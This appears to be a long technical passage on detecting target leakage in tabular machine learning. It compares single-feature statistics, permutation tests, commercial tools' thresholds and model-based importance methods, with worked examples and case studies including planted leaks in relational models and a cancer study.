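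The AUROC of a single feature, A, treats the feature's values as risk scores. A value of A near 0 is as suspicious as one near 1, because a model can reverse the order, so a screen should use the larger of A and 1 − A. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the values, it captures relations that always rise or always fall, but not U-shaped ones. A small model trained on that feature alone can capture these too. For example, a decision tree can learn that very low and very high blood pressure are both dangerous.

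Text columns need out-of-fold target encoding before they are tested, because ordinary target encoding uses each row's own label and would make harmless columns look like leaks. The screening program targetleak, released in 2026, uses out-of-fold encoding and gives a column of 120 randomly assigned cities an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance level.

For a numeric label, the usual counterpart of the AUROC is R², the share of the label's variance that a model explains. In another of Guts's tables, the label is annual income in dollars and one feature is monthly salary in pounds. Income is always 15.78 times the salary, so R² is 1.

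Measures of overall fit can be low even when a feature reveals the label for a small group of rows. An early version of the program targetleak missed a column that marked the top 2% of rows by revenue because it used rank correlation, the correlation between two variables' ranks. Such a column's rank correlation with revenue is only 0.24. The program now measures how well revenue separates the marked rows from the rest.

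### Mutual information

Mutual information compares how often each pair of values occurs with how often it would occur if the feature and the label were independent:

I(x; y) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

The sum runs over every feature value a and label value b, and p is the share of rows with that value or pair of values. Alteryx's *Automated Data Insights* points out that this measure works for text columns as well as numeric ones.

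An example in the documentation of EvalML, Alteryx's open-source library for automated machine learning, shows how mutual information can differ from correlation. *evalml.guardrails.detect_label_leakage* lists five rows in which a column called "leak" equals the label four times and contains 61 instead of 40 in the remaining row. The correlation is 0.88, but the mutual information is as high as it can be because each feature value occurs with only one label value.

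But the same would be true of five different random numbers. Estimates of mutual information are too high when a column has many values and few rows for each. With a balanced yes-or-no label and 1,000 rows, a column of 120 cities unrelated to the label appears to carry about 0.09 bits of information about it. A patient number that is unique to each row appears to carry the full 1 bit.

Laboratory measurements pose the same problem because nearly every value may be unique. Programs therefore group or compare nearby values instead of counting each one separately. *Feature Correlation*, a guide for the plotting library Yellowbrick, warns users to specify which features are discrete because discrete and continuous features require different calculations.

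### A kernel measure of dependence

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures whether rows with similar feature values also tend to have similar labels. It uses a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two values. A common choice for numbers is

k(x_i, x_j) = exp( −(x_i − x_j)² / (2σ²) )

This equals 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a speed set by σ. For a yes-or-no label, the kernel can simply be 1 if two rows have the same label and 0 if they differ. With n rows, the feature similarities form an n × n matrix K and the label similarities a matrix L. The estimate is

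HSIC = (1/n²) trace(K H L H), where H = I − (1/n) 11ᵀ

I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ is a matrix of ones. Multiplying by H on both sides subtracts the row and column averages, and the trace then adds up the products of matching entries. With the label kernel above, the formula simplifies to

HSIC = 2p²(1 − p)² (S₁₁ + S₀₀ − 2S₁₀)

Here p is the share of positive labels, S₁₁ is the average similarity between two positive rows, S₀₀ between two negative rows, and S₁₀ between a positive and a negative row. If the feature is independent of the label, the three averages are equal in a large sample and the HSIC is zero.

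Suppose patients are split equally among four blood pressures, 80, 120, 140 and 180, and all those at 80 and 180 die while the rest survive. The correlation between blood pressure and death is 0, and the AUROC is 0.5. But with σ = 20, S₁₁ is 0.50, S₀₀ is 0.80 and S₁₀ is 0.07, so the HSIC is 2 × 0.0625 × 1.16, or 0.14.

With the exponential kernel, the HSIC can detect any kind of dependence if there are enough rows, and it can compare several columns at once. However, its size is hard to interpret. When 2% of patients die, the factor in front of the brackets is 0.0008, so even a perfect leak has a tiny HSIC. An analyst needs to choose a sensible σ and judge the result with a permutation test. The HSIC also takes a lot of computation, since 10,000 rows require 100 million similarities.

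### Values whose rows all share one label

A column can reveal the label for a few rows and be useless for the others. In the Titanic passenger table, 121 of the 1,309 people have a number identifying their recovered body, and all 121 died. Predicting death from whether this column is filled in gives an AUROC of only 0.575, and targetleak originally missed the leak.

The program now looks for repeated values, including blanks, whose rows all have the same label. If a share p of all rows has that label and m rows have the value, the chance of this happening without any dependence is about

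pᵐ

In a dataset on printing defects, 42.2% of the 540 rows are defective, including all 55 that lack a solvent type. If missing values were unrelated to defects, the chance of that would be about 0.422⁵⁵, or 2.5 × 10⁻²¹. Seven measurements are missing from roughly the same rows, probably because workers abandoned the run when the defect appeared. In that case, the test flags all seven for the same reason, and whether they leak the label depends on when workers normally take the measurements.

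targetleak also requires the value to cover at least 5% of the rows. Without this condition, the check flagged 4,283 of the 4,296 features in one dataset. But the condition makes the check blind to some leaks of rare outcomes. If 2% of patients die, a value that occurs only among patients who died can never cover 5% of the table.

Suppose the larger hospital table lists 200 patients who died and 9,800 who survived, and staff enter a code for 20 of those who died and none of the survivors. If the code were unrelated to death, the chance that all 20 coded patients died would be about 0.02²⁰, or 10⁻³⁴. The code covers only 0.2% of the rows but 10% of the deaths, so a minimum share of the deaths, such as 5%, would suit this table better than a minimum share of all rows.

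### Permutation tests

A permutation test estimates how often a statistic as large as the observed one would occur by chance:

1. Calculate the statistic, such as the AUROC, from the real feature and labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the rows and leave the feature as it is.
3. Calculate the statistic again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say B = 999.
5. Count the number of shuffles, b, in which the statistic was at least as large as the real one. The p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1).

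If three of the 999 shuffles equal or exceed the real value, p is 0.004. The smallest possible p-value is 0.001, because the formula counts the real arrangement of labels along with the shuffles. When each patient has several rows with the same label, the test has to shuffle labels between patients, not between individual rows. Otherwise it treats repeated rows as independent evidence and p is too small.

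Any step that uses the labels has to be repeated after each shuffle. At first, targetleak didn't recompute target-encoded columns after shuffling, and a four-category noise column passed its test 3.7% of the time instead of the intended 0.05%. Korkmaz found a milder version of this error when testing the predictions of whole models. When the labels were shuffled but the predictions were held fixed, 7.8% of datasets with no signal gave significant results at the 5% level. Retraining after every shuffle corrects this, but would have extended the simulations from about 75 minutes to over 100 hours.

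For a numeric column, a formula can replace the shuffling. If there are n₁ positive and n₀ negative rows and few ties, the AUROC of a useless feature varies around 0.5 with a standard error of

√( (n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₀) )

One of targetleak's example reports covers 632 positive and 568 negative rows, which gives a standard error of 0.0167 for the AUROC at chance. The column "cancellation_reason" has an AUROC of 1.00, which is 29.9 standard errors above the chance value of 0.5.

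Ties can make this formula very misleading. The code that staff entered for 20 of the 200 deaths has an AUROC of 0.55, which is 2.4 standard errors above chance by this formula. Correcting for the tie among the 9,980 patients without the code raises that to 31 standard errors.

### Correcting for the number of columns

If 1,000 columns are all unrelated to the label, about 50 will have p-values below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides this limit by the number of columns, so each column needs a p-value of at most 0.00005. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but requires at least 19,999 shuffles per column.

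Another method needs less computation because it uses the same shuffled labels for every column. After each shuffle, the analyst calculates every column's statistic and keeps only the largest. After 999 shuffles, the analyst flags columns whose real statistic exceeds 95% of these maxima. This also accounts for correlation between columns.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position k at which the p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and flags the first k columns. With 1,000 columns, the threshold for the fifth-smallest p-value is 0.00025. If the tests are independent, on average at most 5% of the flagged columns will be unrelated to the label.

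Corrections for testing many columns matter most in small tables. targetleak raises its threshold as the number of columns grows, because otherwise 60 columns of noise on 20 rows could produce a "critical leak" by chance.

### Why significance is the wrong test in large tables

None of these corrections prevents alarms about legitimate features, because those features also depend on the label. As a table grows, even a very weak dependence becomes statistically significant. In a table the size of the hospital database described earlier (422,534 admissions), with a 2% death rate, a feature with an AUROC of 0.513 would be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 columns, and so would almost every useful column.

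Korkmaz's simulations show the same effect for whole models. The simulated datasets had real signal and no leaks. The table shows the share of datasets in which a permutation test of the model's predictions was significant.

| Rows | Significant results without any leak |
|---|---|
| 100 | 57% |
| 250 | 82% |
| 500 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

The test worked as intended by detecting a relation between predictions and labels. A p-value can help an analyst dismiss a high score that came from a handful of rows. To decide which columns are suspicious, the analyst also needs to consider how strong the dependence is.

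### Default thresholds in current tools

Most tools flag a feature when a measure of its dependence on the label exceeds a fixed threshold. EvalML's early check used correlation, with a default threshold of 0.95. In a later version, Alteryx kept that threshold but made mutual information, scaled from 0 to 1, the default statistic and correlation an option. With either statistic, the warning still describes the column as "95.0% or more correlated with the target" and suggests dropping it.

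H2O's Driverless AI, a commercial program that builds models automatically, first trains a model on all the features to find the important ones. According to *Data leakage and shift detection in Driverless AI*, it then trains a simple model on each important feature alone. Its default AUROC or R² thresholds are 0.95 for detecting leakage, 0.8 for notifying the user about a feature and 0.999 for dropping it.

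DataRobot's *Data quality checks* describes a similar check that scores each feature's importance with a normalized Gini coefficient. For a yes-or-no label, this coefficient normally equals 2 × AUROC − 1. The program warns about features that score above 0.85 and by default excludes those above 0.975 from automated modelling. These limits correspond to AUROCs of about 0.93 and 0.99.

Other products use different thresholds. One AI, which makes predictions from personnel data, trains a random forest on each column. One Model's *What does One AI mean when it marks a column as a suspicious variable* gives AUROC thresholds of 0.7 for marking a column as suspicious and 0.85 for removing it automatically. BlueCast, an open-source library, checks numeric columns with a default correlation threshold of 0.9 and has a separate function for categorical columns.

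One AI would therefore remove a column with an AUROC of 0.86 from the model, Driverless AI would show a notification, and DataRobot's check would not flag it. The thresholds may differ partly because each company's customers predict different things, but the documentation doesn't give a derivation for any of them.

### Leaks that pass

The table shows three of the statistics for four invented columns that leak the label. For the balanced copy, the label is positive in half the rows. The two hospital codes come from the dataset in which 2% of patients died.

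| Column | Correlation | AUROC | Label's uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced copy of the label, 3% of values flipped | 0.94 | 0.97 | 81% |
| Palliative-care code, in 60% of deaths and 2.5% of survivors | 0.43 | 0.79 | 29% |
| Rare code, in 10% of deaths and no survivors | 0.31 | 0.55 | 8% |
| One of two columns that determine the label only together | 0 | 0.50 | 0% |

If a feature copies a balanced label but has a share q of its values flipped, its correlation with the label is 1 − 2q. With q = 0.03, the correlation is 0.94, so a threshold of 0.95 misses a copy that is 97% correct. Mutual information falls even faster as q grows. EvalML kept its threshold at 0.95 when it switched from correlation to mutual information, which made the check less sensitive to noisy copies. If EvalML's scale corresponds to the last column of the table, its current default flags such copies only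 when fewer than about 0.6% of the values are wrong, compared with 2.5% for correlation.

In the running example, the palliative-care code raised a model's test AUROC from 0.5 to 0.79, yet it exceeds only one of the default thresholds listed above, One AI's limit for suspicious columns. The rare code exceeds none of them. Its AUROC is 0.55 because it ranks a death above a survivor in 10% of pairs and ties in the other 90% (0.10 + 0.90/2). Its correlation with the label is low because the code is absent for 180 of the 200 patients who died.

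The last row is an exclusive or. The features x₁ and x₂ are independent coin tosses, and the label is positive when they differ. The label is positive half the time whatever the value of either feature alone. No statistic calculated from one column can detect this leak, although the two columns together determine the label. The code words that Feng and colleagues added to sentence pairs worked the same way.

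Real tables can come close to this pattern. Suppose the label is whether a hospital stay lasts more than seven days, and the features include the admission date and the date of the last entry in the record. Either date alone says little about the label, but their difference gives the length of the stay. Testing every pair of columns would catch this leak, but 1,000 columns form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Driverless AI might rank both dates as important in its full model but flag neither, because each predicts the label poorly in a one-feature model.

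### Setting the threshold by what is plausible

A fixed threshold can also be so low that it flags legitimate features. In a popular mushroom dataset, smell alone predicts which mushrooms are poisonous with an AUROC of 0.987, and it is legitimate to use because anyone can smell a mushroom before eating it. In education, the same score would be a strong sign of a leak, as were the perfect scores of the first dropout models in *When Administrative Networks Fail*.

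A better threshold is based on an estimate, made before the screen, of how well the best legitimate column could predict the label. Published models give a rough upper limit. Earlier models of new hypertension used many features and had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.81, so a single column that reached 0.80 would be worth investigating, even though 0.80 is far below 0.95.

Suppose doctors at the invented hospital expect no single measurement from the first hour to predict death with an AUROC above 0.70. In the training set, which contains 160 deaths, the palliative-care code has an AUROC of 0.79 (95% confidence interval about 0.75 to 0.83). Even the lower end of the interval is above the doctors' limit, so someone should find out when staff enter the code. The rare code's AUROC is still below the limit, so the screen also needs the check for values whose rows all share one label.

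With more than two classes, the analyst also has to decide whether the score should measure how well a feature separates one class from the rest or how well it separates all of them. Petal length perfectly separates one species of iris from two others, but does not fully separate those two from each other. The tool targetleak used to treat such a feature as a critical leak, but now averages the AUROC over the classes. On a dataset of leaves from 100 species, this change reduced the number of critical alarms from 32 to none.

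### How well automated screens perform

Korkmaz tested a single-feature screen with a threshold equivalent to an AUROC of 0.95 on simulated data with no real signal. The data contained four planted leaks, one of which carried no information in this setting. Of the other three, the screen flagged a noisy copy of the label in all 50 runs but never flagged the average outcome by patient or by batch.

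Korkmaz added three leaking columns to gene data from 2,015 ovarian cancer samples. The screen flagged none of them, although together they raised a model's AUROC from 0.72 to 0.81. The strongest was a copy of the survival outcome with so much noise added that its own AUROC was 0.77.

A joint test did better. It combines all the columns into a few weighted sums, trains a simple model on them and compares the model's score with scores from shuffled labels. The p-value was 0.0099 with the leaking columns and 0.27 without them. But the genes alone predicted survival with a cross-validated AUROC of at least 0.61, so the test missed a real dependence when the leaking columns were removed. In simulations with stronger real signal, the test was significant in every run, with or without a leak. It would also miss an exclusive-or dependence because it uses weighted sums.

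targetleak's developer planted leaks in 20 real datasets. The table shows how many the program found when the leak covered all the rows or only some of them. For the noisy answer, the percentages refer to the strength of the signal.

| Planted leak | 100% | 70% | 40% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column computed from the answer | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Reason code filled in afterwards | 19 of 19 | 19 of 19 | 18 of 19 | 14 of 19 |
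| Measurement missing because of the outcome | 19 of 19 | 19 of 19 | 19 of 19 | 17 of 19 |
| Answer plus noise | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

In the documentation's benchmarks, the program found 281 of 312 leaking columns, or 90%. The overall detection rate is given as 93% because it also counts 120 leaks caused by the split, such as copied rows, all of which the program found. In 28 datasets with no known leaks, the program wrongly flagged 3 of 628 columns. The developer used these benchmarks to find and fix faults in the program, so it may do worse on unfamiliar data. It has not been tested on an exclusive or or on very rare codes like the one in the hospital example.

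When leaks are rare, even a screen with a good detection rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 5 of 1,000 columns leak, and a screen catches 80% of leaking columns and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It will find 4 leaks and raise about 20 false alarms, so only about one alarm in six is correct. Automatically deleting every flagged column would remove about 20 good features, while checking the 24 or so columns by hand might take an afternoon. With targetleak's own rates, the screen would find between 4 and 5 leaks and raise between 4 and 5 false alarms.

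### Which rows to use

The screen should use only the training rows, to avoid the error of selecting features before the split. That error usually makes the test score too high, but here it can make the score too low, because a legitimate blood test that happens to do very well on the test rows is more likely to exceed the threshold and be removed.

Leaving the test rows out of the screen weakens it only slightly, because a column that leaks throughout the table also leaks in the training rows. In cross-validation, a program that removes columns automatically has to repeat the screen within each training set. An analyst who removes a column because staff fill it in after discharge can remove it from the whole table, since that reason doesn't depend on anyone's label.

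### Screening by name and meaning

Some leaks are easier to recognize from a column's description than from its values. In one real dataset, targetleak's developer found seven features whose names began with "label_". Their scores were only 0.60 to 0.76, too low for the program's statistical checks to flag. The program also has a name check that looks for such words, and it flagged 3 of 24,055 label-column pairs in about 100 datasets. Two of the three were false alarms on a speed-dating table, where the label was "match" and a column called "expected_num_matches" held answers to a survey taken before the event.

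A list of forbidden column names is easy to defeat, even by accident. In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated hospital admissions with three leaking columns, including length of stay. A name filter detected the leak in all ten simulated datasets. When they renamed the columns without changing the values, for example from "length of stay" to "severity_index", the filter detected the leak in none of them.

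Guts recommends keeping a data dictionary that explains every column, and asking of each one, "Will I have this feature at prediction time in my workflow?" A second question is what values the column can have at that point. In one of his examples, a lender predicting bad loans has a column that counts late-payment reminders. The column exists when a customer applies, but its value is always zero then.

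Language models can read such descriptions, but they may not apply this test unless they are told the prediction time. Bao and colleagues asked AI agents to choose features for predicting death in hospital and to maximize the AUROC. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Astra each chose leaking columns in 10 of 10 runs. When the instructions said to predict at admission and use no later information, neither model chose leaking columns in any of 10 runs, though with so few runs, each model's true failure rate could still be as high as 31%. Given the same instructions, two older models still chose leaking columns, DeepSeek V3 in 9 of 10 runs and GPT-4o in 4 of 10.

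These agents were building models, so the results don't measure how often an agent screening columns for someone else would detect leakage or raise a false alarm. In a related test, a smaller model, Qwen2.5 14B, assessed 22 completed modelling decisions, and its answers about leakage matched those written by Bao and colleagues in 86% of cases. Outside experts had not yet checked Bao and colleagues' answers.

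Descriptions can also be wrong in ways that are visible only in the code. In *Why Tabular Foundation Models Excel on Relational Data They Have Never Seen* (2026), researchers had an AI agent write database queries to create new features. Two of these, "sql_hist_ignore_rate" and "sql_hist_repeat_rate", were meant to summarize labels from the past week, and their names suggested that they contained only history. But when the prediction date fell midweek, they could include labels from later that same week. The researchers found the error by reading the record of the agent's work and asking the agent to check its own queries.

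## Using a trained model to find leaking features

Statistics calculated one column at a time miss a leak that appears only when two columns, such as the admission date and the date of the last entry, are combined. A model trained on all the columns can use both dates together, so an analyst can train a trial model, measure how much it depends on each column, and investigate the ones it depends on most.

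### Removing a column and refitting

The most direct method is to train the model twice, with and without column j, and compare the errors on held-out rows. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026), a paper on statistical tests for features, defines this leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) importance as

LOCO_j = (1/n) Σ [ ℓ(m₋ⱼ(x₋ⱼ), y) − ℓ(m(x), y) ]

Here m is the model trained on all the columns, m₋ⱼ is the model refitted without column j, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, and the sum runs over n held-out rows. The test that removed mechanical ventilation from the intensive-care model worked this way. Both runs should use the same split so that any difference comes from the column. Korkmaz did this when adding a leaking column.

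LOCO fails when a table contains the same leak twice. An example is a table in which half the patients have a disease, a legitimate blood test allows 70% accuracy, and two identical columns copy the label.

| Columns in the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Blood test and both copies | 100% |
| Blood test and copy 2 | 100% |
| Blood test and copy 1 | 100% |
| Blood test only | 70% |

Removing either copy doesn't make the predictions worse, because the other still reveals the label, so both have a LOCO importance of zero. The blood test also scores zero, because it adds nothing when a copy of the label is available. Real records often repeat a leak like this. For example, a death might appear as a discharge status, a date of death and a cancelled appointment.

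*iLOCO* (2025) addresses this by also removing columns in pairs. It adds the losses from removing each column alone and subtracts the loss from removing both. For the two copies, the result is 0 + 0 − 30 = −30 points of accuracy. For two columns that determine a balanced label only together, removing either or both lowers accuracy by 50 points, so the result is 50 + 50 − 50 = +50. A negative value therefore indicates redundant columns, and a positive value indicates columns that work together.

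A third copy would hide the leak again, because removing any two copies would leave one behind. *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) recommends removing several columns at once when they depend on each other. An analyst could remove everything that came from one form or one database table, much like the nested feature sets in the autism and steam-trap studies.

### Shuffling a column

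Permutation importance avoids refitting. The analyst keeps the trained model, shuffles one column among the held-out rows and measures how much accuracy falls.

When a leak is duplicated, the effect of shuffling one copy depends on how the model uses both. If the model uses only copy 1, shuffling copy 1 lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%, and shuffling copy 2 has no effect. If the model gives both copies equal weight and uses the blood test to break ties, shuffling either copy lowers accuracy to 85%, because the copies still agree on the correct label in half the rows and the blood test is right in 70% of the others.

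*Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) shows that correlation between columns lowers LOCO importance but does not affect importance measured by shuffling without refitting, so shuffling is a useful second check. But when two columns are identical, training may still put all the weight on one of them, and the other will look harmless.

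Shuffling can also create impossible rows, such as one where a patient leaves hospital before arriving. The model must then predict outcomes for cases unlike any it was trained on, the problem named in the title of *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019). One remedy is to shuffle a column only among rows with similar values in the other columns, but this hides duplicates again. Among rows where copy 2 is 1, copy 1 is also always 1, so shuffling it changes nothing.

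### Dividing the credit among columns

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. To calculate them, the analyst adds the columns to the model one at a time, records how much each one improves accuracy, and averages each column's improvement over every possible order.

In the example, accuracy starts at 50%, the same as guessing. Copy 1 adds 50 percentage points if it comes first, 30 if only the blood test comes before it, and nothing if copy 2 comes before it. The average over the six orders is 21.7 points. The table compares the three methods. The shuffling result assumes that the model weights both copies equally.

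| Column | Removing and refitting | Shuffling | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 0 | 15 | 21.7 |
| Copy 2 | 0 | 15 | 21.7 |
| Blood test | 0 | 0 | 6.7 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the full improvement of 50 points. They also reveal two columns that help only when used together, because each would receive 25 points.

Shapley values take a lot of computation. Twenty columns have 1,048,576 subsets, while LOCO examines only the 20 that lack a single column, as *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) points out. Programs such as SHAP therefore approximate the values, and their results depend on what they substitute for the missing columns. Duplicates also split the credit, so with ten copies of the label instead of two, each would receive only 4.8 points. *Feature Importance* (2023) concludes that correlation between features makes both LOCO and Shapley values hard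 to interpret.

Integrated gradients is a faster method for models whose output changes smoothly with their inputs. It moves gradually from a baseline b, such as a row of zeros, to the actual row x, and adds up how much each column changes the model's score F along the way:

IG_j = (x_j − b_j) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_j ( b + α(x − b) ) dα

The results for all the columns add up to F(x) − F(b). Suppose the score is the sum of the two copies, capped at 1. When both copies are 1, a small change to either has no effect, so the slope there is zero. But on the way from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the score rises until both copies reach 0.5, and each receives half the credit. A single calculation covers every column, but duplicates still split the credit, so each may fall below a cutoff.

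### Leaks placed only in the labelled examples

In September 2026, a team at the software company SAP published two papers that used integrated gradients to look for leaks the team had planted. Upendra and colleagues studied relational in-context learning, in which a model receives labelled examples of a new task and predicts the labels of new cases, called queries, without further training. In their setup, a pretrained network called Griffin summarizes each row and its linked records as 512 numbers. A second pretrained model, TabPFN, predicts the labels from these summaries.

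The first paper added 20 columns computed from the labels. Fourteen were in the main table, three in a directly linked table and three in a table two links away. It included these columns in the labelled examples but not in the queries.

An ordinary leak raises a test score, but this one tended to lower it, because the model could infer from the examples a rule that it could not apply to the queries. The hospital model fails in a similar way when it is used without the billing codes.

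The table shows the results with three of the main-table leaks, each of which determined the label exactly. The scores are macro-F1, averaged over the tasks in each dataset.

| Dataset | Without leaks | With leaks | After removing flagged columns | Leaks flagged | Other columns flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rel-event (2 tasks) | 0.674 | 0.500 | 0.589 | 3 of 3 | 16 |
| rel-trial (1 task) | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.434 | 2 of 3 | 0 |
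| rel-avito (2 tasks) | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

To find the leaks, the team calculated integrated gradients using a simple linear classifier in place of TabPFN. The resulting ranking was good, with an AUROC (here the chance that a leaking column ranks above an ordinary one) above 0.9 on all five tasks. Deciding which columns to remove was much harder. The team flagged columns whose scores were extreme under a normal distribution, with a Bonferroni-style correction for the number of columns.

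On rel-event, which concerns users of an events website, this cutoff flagged 17 columns even when there were no leaks. Removing them lowered the average F1 from 0.674 to 0.587. The score was almost exactly the same after the team removed the leaks along with 16 legitimate columns, so removal seems to have undone most or all of the damage from the leaks. The remaining loss probably came from deleting useful columns.

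The result on rel-trial, which covers clinical trials, resembles the example with duplicate leaks. The method flagged two leaks but missed the third, which ranked sixth, and removing the two did not improve the score. When the team removed all three by hand, F1 returned to about its original level. Upendra and colleagues suggest that the credit may have been split among the leaks, leaving the third below the cutoff.

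On rel-avito, a dataset from a classified-ads website, the leaking columns ranked high, but none reached the cutoff. They did not change TabPFN's F1, so the score provides no evidence that TabPFN used them. A decision tree given the same columns in both training and test rows predicted every label correctly, which shows that the columns contained enough information to do so.

Leaks in linked tables did little damage in these tests, but trying to remove them could make predictions worse. On rel-event, F1 was 0.691 with the three leaks two links away, slightly higher than without them. After the team removed the flagged columns, F1 fell to 0.528.

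It is unclear how much of the damage from the main-table leaks came from label information. On one of the rel-event tasks, each of the 14 main-table columns lowered F1 when added alone, even the uninformative copy of the label with 50% mistakes. The models may also be sensitive to any column that appears in the examples but not in the queries. Adding a column of random numbers to the examples would measure that effect.

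### The same leak in different models

The second paper by Upendra and colleagues used 13 tasks, with a baseline system and four variants that each differed from the baseline in one component. The table shows how the three main-table leaks changed F1 on two of the tasks.

| Version | Predicting clicks on ads | Predicting trial outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −0.65 | −0.14 |
| More rounds of passing information between tables | −0.92 | +0.12 |
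| Griffin pretrained on different data | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| TabICLv2 instead of TabPFN | −0.99 | +0.14 |
| Another network instead of Griffin | −0.87 | +0.15 |

All five versions had an F1 of 1.00 on the click task without the added leaks. Predicting clicks perfectly is suspicious, so the original columns may already leak the label. The three leaks did not affect the version with different pretraining data, but adding all 20 lowered its F1 by 0.90.

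Upendra and colleagues suggest that a leak can change the rule a model infers in a way that happens to suit a particular test set, so the increases on the trial task do not mean that the leaks improved those models. They therefore measure the damage as the distance from the clean score in either direction.

A leak can also change which model scores best. On one task, the version with more rounds of passing information scored 0.70 without leaks, and the baseline scored 0.63. With the three main-table leaks, the baseline was ahead, 0.51 to 0.49. Across all leak settings, the order of a version and the baseline reversed in 32 of the 92 comparisons that were not ties. In 20 of those reversals, the scores differed by more than 0.01 both with and without leaks. The experiments used one fixed sample, so some of the smaller reversals may be due to chance.

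The team also compared three ways to rank suspicious columns in the baseline system. The table gives the average AUROC over the 13 tasks.

| Method | Three main-table leaks | All 20 leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Removing one column at a time | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Mutual information | 0.69 | 0.61 |

The low score for mutual information is surprising because each of the three main-table leaks determines the label. Legitimate columns with many distinct values may have ranked above the leaks, since such columns inflate estimates of mutual information. Removing one column at a time worked better than expected from the duplicate example, perhaps because the pretrained Griffin network stays fixed and each extra column changes its summaries. With only the leaks two links away, no method had an AUROC above 0.59.

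The ranking was more useful as a list for a person to check than as a basis for automatic deletion. In runs with the main-table leaks, the five highest-ranked columns included at least one leak 88% of the time and two thirds of the leaks on average. In one run, automatic deletion removed all three leaks but also ten original columns, and the score moved further from its clean value.

A final test used SAP's own sales data without artificial leaks. For each of four tasks, the suspect columns were the answers to other prediction tasks on the same data. For example, when the model had to predict the delivery terms for one item, the delivery terms of the whole order were suspect. Including the suspect columns lowered the average F1 from 0.362 to 0.293, and removing the flagged columns raised it only to 0.294. Nearly all the drop came from one task. Upendra and colleagues do not claim that every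 suspect column would be unavailable in practice.

### Eight columns removed from a cancer study

In *A leakage-aware and interpretable machine learning framework for ovarian cancer prediction*, Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi (2026) used data from a US screening trial with 78,209 women, 518 of whom had ovarian cancer. Some features were unusually strong predictors in a preliminary analysis, so the researchers looked more closely and removed eight that recorded events after diagnosis or at the end of follow-up. These included whether the woman had died, how many days she was followed and her age when cancer was diagnosed.

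The study did not report a score with the eight features included, so it does not show how much they had inflated the results. Without them, the best models had an AUROC of 0.84 on a test set of 208 women, half of whom had cancer.

The final model relied far more on one remaining feature, ph_ovar_sqx, than on any other. Shuffling it lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the next feature. Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi describe it as recording whether a woman had ovarian or related cancers before completing a questionnaire, and they judge it free of leakage.

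The trial's documentation casts doubt on that judgement. In the National Cancer Institute's *Ovary Person (ovar_prsn) Data Dictionary* (2024), the ovarian cancer label covers cancers diagnosed during the trial. The feature covers cancers before the questionnaire, and a separate column covers cancers before the trial. According to the National Cancer Institute's *PLCO Supplemental Questionnaire User Guide*, the questionnaire was introduced 13 years into the trial, and participants completed it a median of nine years after joining.

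Suppose a woman joined in 1996, was diagnosed with ovarian cancer in 2001 and completed the questionnaire in 2006. Her label is "yes", and so is her entry for ph_ovar_sqx, because both record the same cancer. The guide suggests using a related column to find people who had cancer before the questionnaire, since some analyses exclude them.

The study also kept a similar column from another questionnaire, ph_ovar_dhq. Shuffling it lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, but it could still leak the diagnosis, since the first column may already contain much of the same information. Retraining without both columns would show how much the score depends on them. The researchers could also compare each woman's diagnosis date with the date of her questionnaire to count how many cancers the columns reveal.

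Even the date of the questionnaire could leak the label. Women who died before 2006 could not complete it, and the study replaced some missing numbers with the column's median. If it did so for this date, many of the women without a questionnaire would have the same value, and a model could use that value to recognize them. The number of days until the questionnaire was the third most important feature in the shuffling test.

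### Running a trial model before the real test

Apicella and colleagues object that explanation methods usually work on trained models, so they can locate a misleading feature after training but cannot prevent the problem. They compare models that rely on such features to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

The objection holds for a model that has already produced the published score. But an analyst can train a trial model earlier, using only the training rows. The analyst splits these rows into two parts, trains on one and measures each column's importance on the other. After investigating the highest-ranked columns and removing any leaks, the analyst trains a new model and evaluates it on the test set, which was not used in the search.

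A trial with one model can miss a leak that affects another, so it should include the type of model that the analyst plans to use, and preferably a few others. On the click task, for example, the three main-table leaks had no effect on the version of SAP's system with different pretraining data, but they ruined the version with TabICLv2. Refitting without each column can also take a lot of computation, since a table with 1,000 columns requires 1,001 models.

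### Information, use and legitimacy

A column can contain information about the label without a particular model using it, and neither fact determines whether the column is legitimate. The table shows how these three properties can combine.

| Column | Informative about the label | Affects the model's score | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age in the hospital table | yes | yes | yes |
| Palliative-care code | yes | yes | no |
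| Copy 2, in a model that uses only copy 1 | yes | no | no |
| Main-table leaks on rel-avito | yes | no | no |
| Label copy with 50% mistakes on rel-event | no | yes | no |

Single-feature statistics address the first of these questions. Removal, shuffling and attribution methods address the second, and they can disagree because each measures something different. *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on software for these methods, notes that importance scores based on prediction errors measure how much a model relies on a feature under a particular change, such as shuffling, not dependence in general.

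*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) distinguishes the information a feature gives about the label on its own from the information it adds once other features are known. Copy 2 fully determines the label on its own but adds nothing once copy 1 is known. According to the guide, no single importance score can measure both, so a low LOCO score is weak evidence that a column doesn't leak the label.

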